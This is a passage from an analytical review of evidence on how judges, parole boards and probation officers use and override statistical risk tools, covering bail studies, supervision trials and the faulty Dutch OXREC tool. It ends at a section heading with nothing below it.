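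A judge may override a tool because she is more cautious than its designers or because she thinks it has misjudged someone. To measure only her judgment of people, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have missed court or had a new arrest. The measure for each judge is

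Δ = M − M(tool)

where M is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released and M(tool) is the estimated rate if the tool had chosen the same number. A judge who ranks people exactly as the tool does gets zero, however cautious she is. A positive figure means that her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

Chance assignment helps to estimate M(tool), which includes people whom the judge detained. The judges worked in shifts, so those on similar shifts saw a similar mix of defendants. Some released nearly everyone below a given score, while others released fewer. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's value there is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group, including those whom some judges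 detained. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on what one assumes about the detained people.

Using it, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. They published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same 90 percent figure.

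The comparison with random choice is the weaker of the two. It depends on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have missed court or had a new arrest if judges had released everyone. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released missed court or had a new arrest. These figures imply a rate of only about 9 percent for the detained defendants, which would mean that judges detained people who were safer than the ones they released. That is possible, but the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and a change of that size would move the rate for detained defendants by about 6 points in either direction, so they could easily have been riskier than the people judges released.

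The comparison with the tool depends less on extending the line, because at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everybody. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the outcomes most favourable to the judges beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The results were similar when they counted only arrests for violence, so the judges were not simply accepting missed court dates to prevent serious crimes.

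### What the better judges did differently

The other 10 percent of judges, about six people, did better than the tool, though the true share could be close to zero or above 20 percent. Luck does not explain all of the variation between judges. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise.

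To find out what set the better judges apart, they divided the 62 into two groups. A judge counted as better with only a more than one in ten chance of outperforming the tool, so the better group probably includes some who did not. As a group, though, the better judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the tool's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

The better judges overrode recommendations about as often as the others. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the better group. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

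Both groups also treated the tool's own predictors in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information that the tool left out. Most of this information was in a printed report, which judges generally read and acted on before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They paid too little attention to violence against an adult and to aggravating factors that a pretrial officer had noted, such as a threat to a victim, even though these did predict misconduct.

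The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a judge in this group heard the case of someone accused of committing a killing or another serious violent crime while on bail, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts, and the decisions did not become noticeably more accurate. The better judges hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

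The better judges' results could also come partly from the supervision they ordered. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, and they used money bail less. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a sign that these judges understood defendants' needs. But if supervision or treatment reduces misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will seem better at predicting who is safe. Random assignment does not rule this out, because judges with similar defendants can still set different conditions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also call the evidence on the better judges suggestive, because there were only 62 judges.

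### Correct records behind a wrong score

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists two reasons to let a person override an algorithm: errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how staff deal with errors. The example comes from outside criminal justice, at a child-welfare hotline where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate.

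In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that turns county records on a family into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that the county will remove a child from home is 18 or more, a flag appears, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. A fault made some database searches return zeros in place of real figures, so workers saw some scores that were too low or, less often, too high, mostly by small amounts.

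Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen, in 10,946 reports up to December 2017. Workers paid attention to the tool. Among cases that met the criteria for a flag, they sent 65 percent for investigation before the tool arrived and 77 percent afterwards. But they sent about the same share whether the flag appeared or was missing by mistake. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times those for reports with the same correct score and no error. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since the county was also more likely to offer those families services or reopen an old case.

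Errors in the other direction were harder to study because only 41 reports had a flag that should not have been there. Workers sent these reports for investigation more often than reports without a flag, which may mean they deferred to the flag, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Fogliato and colleagues point out that the fault was not random. They could partly predict the size of an error from the details of a case, and neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than even their correct scores suggested. In that case, workers may have responded to an alarming phone call without noticing anything wrong with the score. The evidence that workers chose well is also incomplete, because outcomes are missing for reports that nobody investigated, and an offer of services is the county's own decision, not a measure of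 harm to a child. Still, the workers clearly did not always follow the score.

The staff were well placed to check the tool because they had heard the call and could open the same records that the software had misread, and many had done the job before the tool existed. Staff with less access might do worse. The closest criminal-justice parallel that Fogliato and colleagues cite is a 2012 study by Bushway and others of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but they became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low, so they caught only some of the errors.

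The useful fact was in a record that staff could look up, as with Philadelphia's out-of-county convictions. A fact like that is easier to use well than an impression of someone's character.

### What forecasts and recommendations do to a decision

A tool can also change people's decisions without giving them a level to override. Pennsylvania's state parole board began receiving forecasts from a random forest, the same kind of model as Philadelphia's, while the board was still assembling the system. Each forecast predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime or no arrest, with a rating of its reliability. Only some forecasts were ready before the parole interview, mainly because of delays with the data. This worked a little like an experiment, though it was unplanned, unlike the randomised trial of a bail tool in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*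 (2020).

*An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016) compares parole decisions made with and without a forecast, using 35,842 interviews from October 2012 to July 2014. The board granted parole in 61 percent of cases without a forecast and 58 percent of cases with one. The two groups were alike in most respects, but 54 percent of those with a forecast were in prison for a violent offence, against 34 percent of the others, because the board at first gave violent cases priority for forecasts. The board paroled 52 percent of people with violent convictions and 62 percent of the rest, so this imbalance alone could explain about 2 points of the 3-point difference in parole rates.

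Board members were less likely to parole people with a forecast of violence even when the forecast arrived too late for them to see it. Berk and Fink attribute this to members already having much of the same information in their files. But seeing the forecast seems to have mattered for people at their first parole interview who had no violent conviction but had a highly reliable forecast of violence. The board paroled 54 percent of them when it had not seen the forecast and 39 percent when it had. Among people with a violent conviction and the same forecast, the figures were 40 and 41 percent. Perhaps members learned something new from the forecast mainly when the conviction was not violent.

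Berk and Fink also argue that the forecasts changed which people the board released. They built one model of the decisions the board made with forecasts and another of those it made without them, then applied both to the same people. For first interviews, the models' predictions differed in about 13 percent of cases. But each model matched the board's decisions only about 70 percent of the time, so their predictions would differ fairly often even if the forecasts had made no difference. The rate was highest, at 30 percent, for people sent back to prison for breaking parole, a group in which the board's decisions had little to do with forecast risk. To estimate how much of the difference was noise, one could split the cases decided without forecasts in half, build a model from each half and count how often the two models' predictions differed.

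After the forecasts were introduced, the odds of a violent re-arrest during supervision fell by 34 percent and the odds of a non-violent re-arrest fell by 9 percent. Berk and Fink estimate that this meant roughly 150 fewer violent and 200 fewer non-violent arrests over two years. In the published version, *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2017) concludes that on balance the forecasts led to the reductions.

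That part of the evaluation compares people released in 2011 and most of 2012 with people released in 2013, so anything else that changed around the same time could explain the drop. A reviewer suggested the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a package of state reforms. Berk also acknowledges that board members may have learned about risk from talking to the researchers, apart from any forecast. The drop was convincing only for people at their first interview. Among those who had broken parole before, violent re-arrests rose, though not significantly. The evaluation also doesn't show whether members were right when they went against a forecast. If they refused parole, there was no outcome on parole to check.

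A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information. Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky saw a risk score but no recommendation. From then on, they also received a recommendation, but only in cases that scored below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright attributes the increase to judges taking less of the blame for bad outcomes when they follow a recommendation.

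This supports what probation officers told researchers about blame. It also suggests that some overrides have little to do with the forecast's accuracy, because a judge who trusts a low score may still want someone else to be accountable for the decision. Albright's result concerns what judges decided, so it doesn't show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

### When people add information

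In Allegheny County and among the better bail judges, the helpful information was mostly specific and already on paper, such as a family's case history or a recorded threat to a victim. A shocking case earlier in the week made judges' decisions worse or no better, and so did some facts that were as easy to check as the helpful information, such as an out-of-state address. People often misjudge whether a fact predicts the outcome, even when the fact is true and missing from the model.

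The bail study also gives a reason to read the federal and Ontario results carefully, because they are averages and can hide a few staff who improve on the tool. Those staff are hard to identify. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably say how good any one bail judge was. A probation officer who overrides one forecast in ten would need many years to build a comparable record. An agency can test a type of fact much sooner by combining cases from all its officers. For example, it can check whether people with out-of-county convictions reoffend more often than their forecasts predict.

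## Randomised trials and laboratory studies

Researchers can also randomise assignment themselves by running a trial. Some trials have varied how closely officers supervise people with the same forecast, to test whether moving someone to another supervision level does any good. Others have varied whether a judge sees a score, to test whether the score improves the judge's decisions.

### Less supervision for people at low risk

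Philadelphia's probation department ran its first supervision trial to help it decide whether to reorganise around risk categories. *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders* (Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues, 2010) describes 1,559 people whom an early version of the model had forecast to commit no serious offence within two years. In October 2007 the department randomly assigned 800 of them to two officers, who were meant to have about 400 people each. The other 759 stayed with ordinary officers, whose caseloads averaged about 135. Those officers did not know who was in the trial or who had a low-risk forecast.

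People in the first group had to visit the office once every six months and report by telephone once in between. They averaged 2.4 office visits a year. Everyone else was supposed to visit monthly but averaged only 4.5 visits a year, so the trial compared very light supervision with fairly light supervision.

Over the next year, 16.0 percent of the group with fewer visits had a new charge in Philadelphia, against 15.0 percent of the other group. With groups of this size, the true effect of lighter supervision could range from about 2.6 percentage points fewer people with new charges to 4.6 points more. For serious offences, the figures were 1.6 and 3.0 percent, and the true effect could range from 2.9 points fewer to 0.1 points more. The results are therefore more reassuring about serious crime than about crime in general. Barnes and colleagues say only that they found no evidence that lighter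 supervision was unsafe, which does not prove that it was safe.

The people in the trial had an average of nearly 21 earlier charges, about 29 percent had at some point been charged with a serious offence, and two-thirds had spent time in the city's jails. Their average age was 41, which probably did much to lower their forecast risk. Many officers would have looked at these records and doubted that these people were low risk, yet roughly halving their office visits made no detectable difference to their offending.

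The trial may understate the effect of cutting supervision. Nearly 18 percent of the first group turned out to be ineligible for light supervision, and only 36 percent were on it for the full year, because sentences ended or people went back to ordinary officers after an arrest or a warrant. The analysis kept everyone in their original group, which makes the comparison fair but dilutes any effect. The department also left out people whom judges had sent to specialised units, such as the one for sexual offences, so the trial provides little evidence about policy overrides for those offences.

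The trial also provides little support for the idea that close supervision makes low-risk people worse. The idea is plausible, because people on probation in Philadelphia could wait for hours with only each other to talk to, and those with jobs risked losing them by coming in during working hours. But the earlier evidence for it is weak. In a 1986 study from Georgia, police rearrested 42 percent of low-risk people under intensive supervision and 27 percent of those on regular probation, but the 42 percent was five people out of 12. A larger analysis in 2006 found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

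### More supervision for people at high risk

The department's next trial tested whether extra supervision reduced offending among the people most likely to commit serious crimes. Between May 2010 and April 2011, the department randomly assigned 832 men with new high-risk forecasts, 447 to intensive supervision and 385 to ordinary probation. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes, the intensive group was supposed to have weekly office visits, monthly drug tests and home visits, and an officer with no more than 50 cases who acted on every breach of the rules.

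| Within 12 months | Intensive supervision | Ordinary supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Any new charge | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| Absconded at least once | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| In the city's jails at least once | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Hearing for a technical violation | 29% | 12.4% |

Hyatt and Barnes (2015) report in *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* that the groups also had similar rates of violent, property and drug offences. They had expected that closer surveillance might at least detect crime sooner, but the time to first arrest was almost identical.

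The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The true effect on new charges could be anything from about an 8-point decrease to a 6-point increase. If intensive supervision did reduce new charges, some of the reduction probably came from locking people up.

Part of the increase in absconding may come from how the department counted it. According to CrimeSolutions, the department counted a man as a possible absconder after he missed two scheduled contacts in a row without an excuse. Someone with weekly appointments can do that in two weeks, while someone with monthly appointments needs two months. This counting method is less likely to explain the increase in jail stays. About 12 more men in every 100 went to jail at least once under intensive supervision than under ordinary supervision.

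How officers use the extra contact may matter more than the amount. *Even a Little Bit Helps*, by Barnes, Hyatt and Sherman, reports a related trial that compared 447 people under intensive supervision with 457 who had the same supervision and a 14-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking that gets them into trouble. The group sent to the course was significantly less likely to reoffend, mostly because of a fall in nonviolent crime. Moving someone up a supervision level might therefore help if the higher level includes such a course, even if weekly visits alone would not.

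### When the officer is right about the risk

An officer can be right that a forecast is too low and still achieve nothing by overriding it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what a person will do if nobody intervenes, but a bail decision should depend on how much an intervention would change that.

The same reasoning applies to supervision. Some people will offend however closely an officer watches them, and others will not offend either way. Close supervision prevents an offence only by someone who would offend under light supervision but not under close supervision. It may also provoke offences by people who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble, for example by costing them a job. So for any group:

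offending rate under light supervision − offending rate under close supervision = share prevented − share provoked

Suppose an officer finds an out-of-county conviction and correctly raises the estimate of a man's chance of committing a serious offence from 5 to 12.5 percent. Among 100 men like him, 12 or 13 will commit a serious offence under light supervision. If closer supervision causes as many serious offences as it prevents, the same number will offend when the agency moves all 100 to closer supervision. The agency will use more officer time, and more of the men may go to jail for missed appointments.

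Philadelphia's two trials suggest that when an officer overrides a man's forecast upward, the closer supervision may make no difference. The first trial suggests that a few extra visits will not matter if he is as safe as the model forecast, and the second suggests that weekly visits will not stop him if he is as dangerous as the officer fears. This is a stronger argument against routine upward overrides than the finding that officers often misjudge risk, because it applies even to officers who judge it well.

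Neither trial, however, put low-risk people on weekly visits, as a move from low to high would. Barnes and colleagues warn against applying their result to larger differences in supervision. Officers also did not pick anyone in either trial because of an unusual fact about that person. An average effect close to zero can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that 16 of the 800 people under light supervision had some rare problem, and that cutting their visits raised their chance of a new charge from 20 to 40 percent. About three more of them would have been charged, raising the whole group's rate by 0.4 percentage points, far too little for the trial to detect.

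An officer may therefore have a good case for moving a particular man up, but it has to be based on what supervision will do. If he drinks when nobody tests him and is violent when he drinks, the officer has reason to think both that he is dangerous and that testing him would help. An old robbery in the next county is a reason to think only that he is dangerous.

### A bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin

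The best-known trial of showing a score to a decision-maker took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest there, a court official called a commissioner decides whether the person can be released on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must first deposit cash bail. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and record. It rates the risks of missing court and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

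*Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in Harvard Law School's magazine The Practice, reports that staff printed the assessment for even-numbered cases and withheld it for odd-numbered ones. One commissioner heard the vast majority of cases, so the trial mostly shows how that person responded to the score.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results and found almost no effect on defendants' behaviour. New criminal activity followed in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The score did influence decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45 percent were released on a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score,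 compared with 58 percent otherwise.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that the scores did not separate people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than others. The second is that cash bail rarely changed what people did. Only about 5 percent would have got into trouble on a signature bond but not with cash bail.

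In the interim data, seeing the recommendation made the commissioner about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. If the 5 percent figure is right, bail could change the behaviour of only one in 20 of the people affected, or about three in every 1,000 people overall. The trial would then have had little chance of finding an effect, and its equal crime rates would be weak evidence on whether the score improved the commissioner's judgment.

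*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines judgment more directly, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It counts two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind in a single case. But the county decided by chance whether the commissioner saw the score, so the groups with and without it should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a bond or unnecessary bail. If the share who get a bond falls by two points when the commissioner sees the score, the share who get unnecessary bail must rise by two points.

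By this measure, the score made no significant difference to either kind of error. Seeing it also did not make the commissioner noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to override. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, with the same main conclusions. The county ended randomisation without waiting for any of these results. In a 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt announced that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

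Unlike most probation officers, the commissioner mainly overrode the tool to be more lenient. When shown the assessment, the commissioner gave a signature bond to 48 percent of the people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, but required cash bail from only 11 percent of those for whom it recommended a bond. Following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the commissioner's own decisions, mainly because more people would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily.

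That seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most bail judges did worse than the tool, but their comparison set aside differences in caution. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, while the commissioner required it from 25 percent when deciding without the tool. The commissioner may have been no better at ranking people but made fewer errors because the county had set the tool's threshold for cash bail too low. This commissioner may also have been unusually good. The trial cannot rule that out because it had essentially one decision-maker.

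The comparison also depends on how serious each kind of error is considered to be. For violent crime, the commissioner's decisions were better than the tool's if one missed violent offence counted as no worse than about 2.9 unnecessary bail orders. Above that ratio, the data did not clearly show which was better.

### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges decided from a file containing the charges, the arresting officer's short sworn statement and any criminal records they chose to look up, without meeting the defendant or hearing from any lawyers. Imai and colleagues obtained the material the judges had seen, which researchers can rarely do.

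In Utah, the judges were harsher than the tool. In 52.7 percent of all cases decided without the score, they set cash bail when the tool would have recommended release. With the score, the figure was 46.1 percent. They released someone against the tool's advice in only about 5 percent of cases. Since the scores work the same way everywhere, the difference from Dane County probably comes from the local formulas and how cautious the judges were. The direction of overrides alone therefore does not show whether the score or the staff are wrong about risk.

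Utah judges who had not seen the tool's score did seem to notice something about the people in front of them. Among people the tool would have released, 14.0 percent of those given cash bail had a new offence within two years, against 9.8 percent of those the judges released. The difference is real but modest, much like the one in the federal probation records. When the judge set cash bail and the tool also advised against simple release, the rate was 23.1 percent. Imai and colleagues caution that such raw figures can't show whether the decisions were right, since bail can itself affect what people do.

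The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read, because the software produced no score for them. These people matter most for the question of missing information. The judges' decisions about people with readable records can't show how well the judges would have used an out-of-state conviction that the tool had missed.

Older studies of risk tools, most not randomised, found more encouraging results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts and agencies adopted risk tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the null result from Dane County deserves more weight than their average result.

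### Experiments on distrust and deference

Laboratory experiments can show how people react to a forecast when nobody will blame them for the outcome. The best-known work on distrust is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students had done, and chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person.

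*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. How much they could adjust them made little difference. This suggests that an agency could win officers' acceptance by letting them adjust forecasts within narrow limits, with little loss of accuracy. But with only three categories, as in Philadelphia, the smallest adjustment is a whole supervision level, so an agency would first have to show officers a probability or a score.

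Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review several other experiments in which people saw risk scores for real defendants. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that people changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7 percent of cases. Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw a score made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but did clearly worse than the score alone, so their departures from the score reduced accuracy on average. The score also affected their predictions for Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high.

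Most participants in these experiments are members of the public who are recruited online and read a short summary of each case. Their predictions depend heavily on the set-up. In a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, participants predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. But they learned after each case whether they had been right, and participants in later studies without this feedback did considerably worse. Probation officers may wait two years to learn whether an override was right, so their situation is closer to that of the participants without feedback.

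The summaries also make the task easier than real work in one way, because they contain the same few relevant facts about everybody, without the distracting details of police reports and interviews. As a result, participants usually have no information that the algorithm lacks. The experiments can show that people give a score too little weight when it is based on the same facts they have, which is useful evidence about double counting, but not whether an officer who discovers a missing conviction should depart from the score.

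Research on real magistrates supports the concern that one worrying fact can outweigh several reassuring ones. Dhami and Ayton (2001) gave magistrates bail cases and tried to infer how they made their decisions. For about three-quarters of the magistrates, the best match was a simple rule that used only two facts and did not let good answers on others offset a bad answer on one. Dhami (2003) found a similar pattern in two British courts.

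Training may help people use a score. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo and colleagues tested a version of RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia's prisons use. Participants included members of the public recruited online, students and practitioners in fields such as criminology and data science, and professionals who worked with RisCanvi. Participants made better predictions when they saw the algorithm's forecast, and the gains were clearer among those with relevant training. In group discussions, the professionals did not want a fully automated system but thought the forecasts could help them check their own judgment in difficult cases.

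The evidence on whether people defer too much to algorithms is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges over-rely on risk tools. In Virginia, for example, the effect of a sentencing tool's recommendations faded over time. But Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes and concluded that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably. Both may be right, since staff can override a tool often and still miss the cases in which it is wrong. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should publish evidence that the people overseeing it can do the job and give the public a chance to review and reject the plan.

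## Inspections and case reviews of tools in use

Probation officers in the Netherlands used a faulty risk tool from 2018 until February 2026. They disagreed with it thousands of times a year, but neither they nor their managers found the faults. The Justice and Security Inspectorate, a government watchdog, found them in 2025 by reading the software's code, and describes them in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

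The tool is OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. The country's three probation organisations use it when they advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about a suspect or a convicted person. An officer looks into the person's record, housing, work, relationships, drug use and attitudes, and answers 13 multiple-choice questions. The software calculates the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. For new offences of any kind, a two-year chance below 30 percent is low risk and 50 percent or more is high. The officer then gives a final rating, which can differ from OXREC's if the officer explains why.

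### What was wrong with OXREC

OXREC has one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else, and the software applied each to the wrong group. As a result, prisoners' forecasts were too low and other people's were too high.

The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in custody as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula, which was the correct one for them. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

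The weight for drug misuse was also wrong. OXREC adds up a weight for each answer and converts the total into a probability. For reoffending in general, the software used a drug misuse weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this type of model, that multiplies a drug user's rate of reoffending by about 1.67 instead of about 1.77. A drug user's forecast that should have been 40 percent would have been about 38 percent, so this error distorted forecasts much less than the swap did.

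Other problems came from the model itself. Its developers at Oxford University had estimated the weights from 37,100 people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch services used the model for people on probation and for unconvicted suspects. Before the launch, the developers tested the model on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that its forecasts were much too high. They scaled everyone's forecast down by the same factor, which corrected the average but could not improve how the model ranked people by risk. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

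The Dutch services also defined 11 of the 13 predictors differently. In the Swedish data, a person counted as employed if he did at least four hours' paid work a month. Dutch officers counted voluntary work and looking after children as well. The weight for employment was estimated from paid work, so it may be inaccurate for a full-time parent.

The original model had two more predictors, migration background and severe mental illness such as psychosis. The Dutch services left out migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. The software instead gave everybody 30.75 percent of that predictor's weight, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners with a migration background. The Dutch data did not record severe mental illness, so the software scored everybody as not having one.

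The Inspectorate objects to how the services removed these predictors, although there can be good reasons for leaving one out. If the developers had re-estimated the weights without severe mental illness, related predictors such as drug misuse could have captured some of its effect. The services never had the weights re-estimated, although they had been collecting suitable Dutch data since 2018.

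The missing illness was unusual external information for an officer, because the model's developers had already worked out how much it should raise a forecast but the software had no box for it. An officer who raised the forecast for a man with psychosis was therefore making a correction consistent with the original model. But one of the 13 questions asked about psychological problems in general, so a careful officer could easily have assumed that OXREC had already counted the psychosis and left the forecast alone.

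### How many forecasts were wrong

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate calculated the forecast for each of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, both as the developers intended and as the Dutch software did.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
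| Average error when the forecast was too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average error when the forecast was too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

OXREC's category for any reoffending was wrong for about 21 percent of the combinations of answers. In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectorate rounded this up to about a quarter, and DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". Both make the figure sound like a share of real cases. Officers used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, but multiplying that by 21 percent would not give the number of people in the wrong category, because some combinations are common and others are rare.

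The simulation may also give the wrong impression of which way the errors went. Forecasts of any reoffending were too low for 75 percent of the combinations, but in real cases most of the wrong forecasts could have been too high. The swap lowered the forecasts of people who had spent six months or more in custody, and three of the four possible answers to OXREC's question about time in custody are for these people. If each answer counts equally, they make up exactly 75 percent of the simulation. They are probably a much smaller share of real cases, which include many suspects and people with community sentences, and the swap raised the forecasts of people who had not been in prison.

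The 21 percent might be an underestimate. Of the combinations whose forecast was too high, about 27 percent fell into the wrong category, compared with 19 percent of those whose forecast was too low. But if the simulation counts every combination equally, half of its simulated people have a severe mental illness, far more than in any real caseload. It also counts the missing migration background as an error, although the services had a legal reason to leave it out.

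A correct category here means the one the developers' formula would have given, whether or not the forecast came true. With an AUC of 0.68, even an error-free OXREC would often have ranked people wrongly.

### Why disagreement did not reveal the faults

In 2023 and 2024, officers' final ratings matched OXREC's in 78 percent of cases. In the other 22 percent, or more than 9,500 cases a year, the officer disagreed and was supposed to give a reason. The services therefore had objections that might have pointed to a fault in the tool.

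A single officer could hardly have spotted the error, however. If a man's forecast is 34 percent when it should be 39, nothing about him will show that the figure is wrong. Reoffending would be consistent with either figure, and the Inspectorate notes that officers often do not know whether the people they assess go on to reoffend. The services saw this as a reason to use OXREC, since it could give officers the feedback they lacked, but officers were comparing their judgment with a miscalculated forecast.

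The fault would have been much easier to see across many cases. If officers' judgments were any good, they should have raised forecasts unusually often for prisoners and lowered them unusually often for other people. Comparing forecasts with later convictions, separately for each group, would have been a more direct test. But the services had no routine checks of the tool's accuracy and did too little software testing. No one person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and the people who understood them were spread across three organisations. Arjen Schmidt of the Inspectorate blamed the delay in finding the fault on this lack of checks and expertise, according to Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, a repost of a news report from February 2026.

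The services also taught officers to doubt their own judgment. A training podcast told them to use both OXREC and their own judgment, but added, "Your own judgment is just as reliable as tossing a coin". This overstated the problem, because Dutch officers use structured professional judgment, which has predicted reoffending about as well as statistical tools do. The claim may be more accurate for unstructured hunches, but an officer who believed it would have had no reason to attribute a disagreement with OXREC to an error in the tool.

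The same podcast suggested that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OXREC rated it low should check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the medium category, and adjust their judgment accordingly. This advice would suit a more accurate tool. OXREC's forecasts of general reoffending were off by about five points on average in the simulation, so a gap of one or two points meant very little.

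Officers also saw OXREC's result just before the software asked for their final rating. The Inspectorate warns that this can cause *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first figure they see. Some of the 78 percent agreement may come from officers who would have chosen a different rating without seeing the forecast. The Inspectorate interviewed only five officers. Some said that OXREC counted as much as their own estimate, that they had to think and explain less because of it, or that it could decide a doubtful case. Others said that they still had to justify their rating in full and could depart from the tool.

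A 2021 study by Chantal van den Berg and colleagues at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam suggests that OXREC influences officers' final ratings more than official descriptions indicate. The services have maintained that it only supports an officer's judgment, and the government's Algorithm Register, in its entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, states that the outcome does not guide the final rating. The researchers found that the OXREC score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on final ratings, and that OXREC mattered most for violent reoffending. They did not think it was decisive. Officers and OXREC also draw on much of the same information, so some of this apparent influence may just be agreement.

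Officers could not see the weights behind a forecast, so they could not tell which answers had raised or lowered it. But the formula was public, and someone with a calculator and a person's 13 answers could have checked the percentage in the probation report. The Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OXREC result. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that one predictor, a score for the person's neighbourhood, could lead to ethnic profiling. The services and the responsible minister rejected the criticism, and the services took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination.

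### What happened after the Inspectorate's warning

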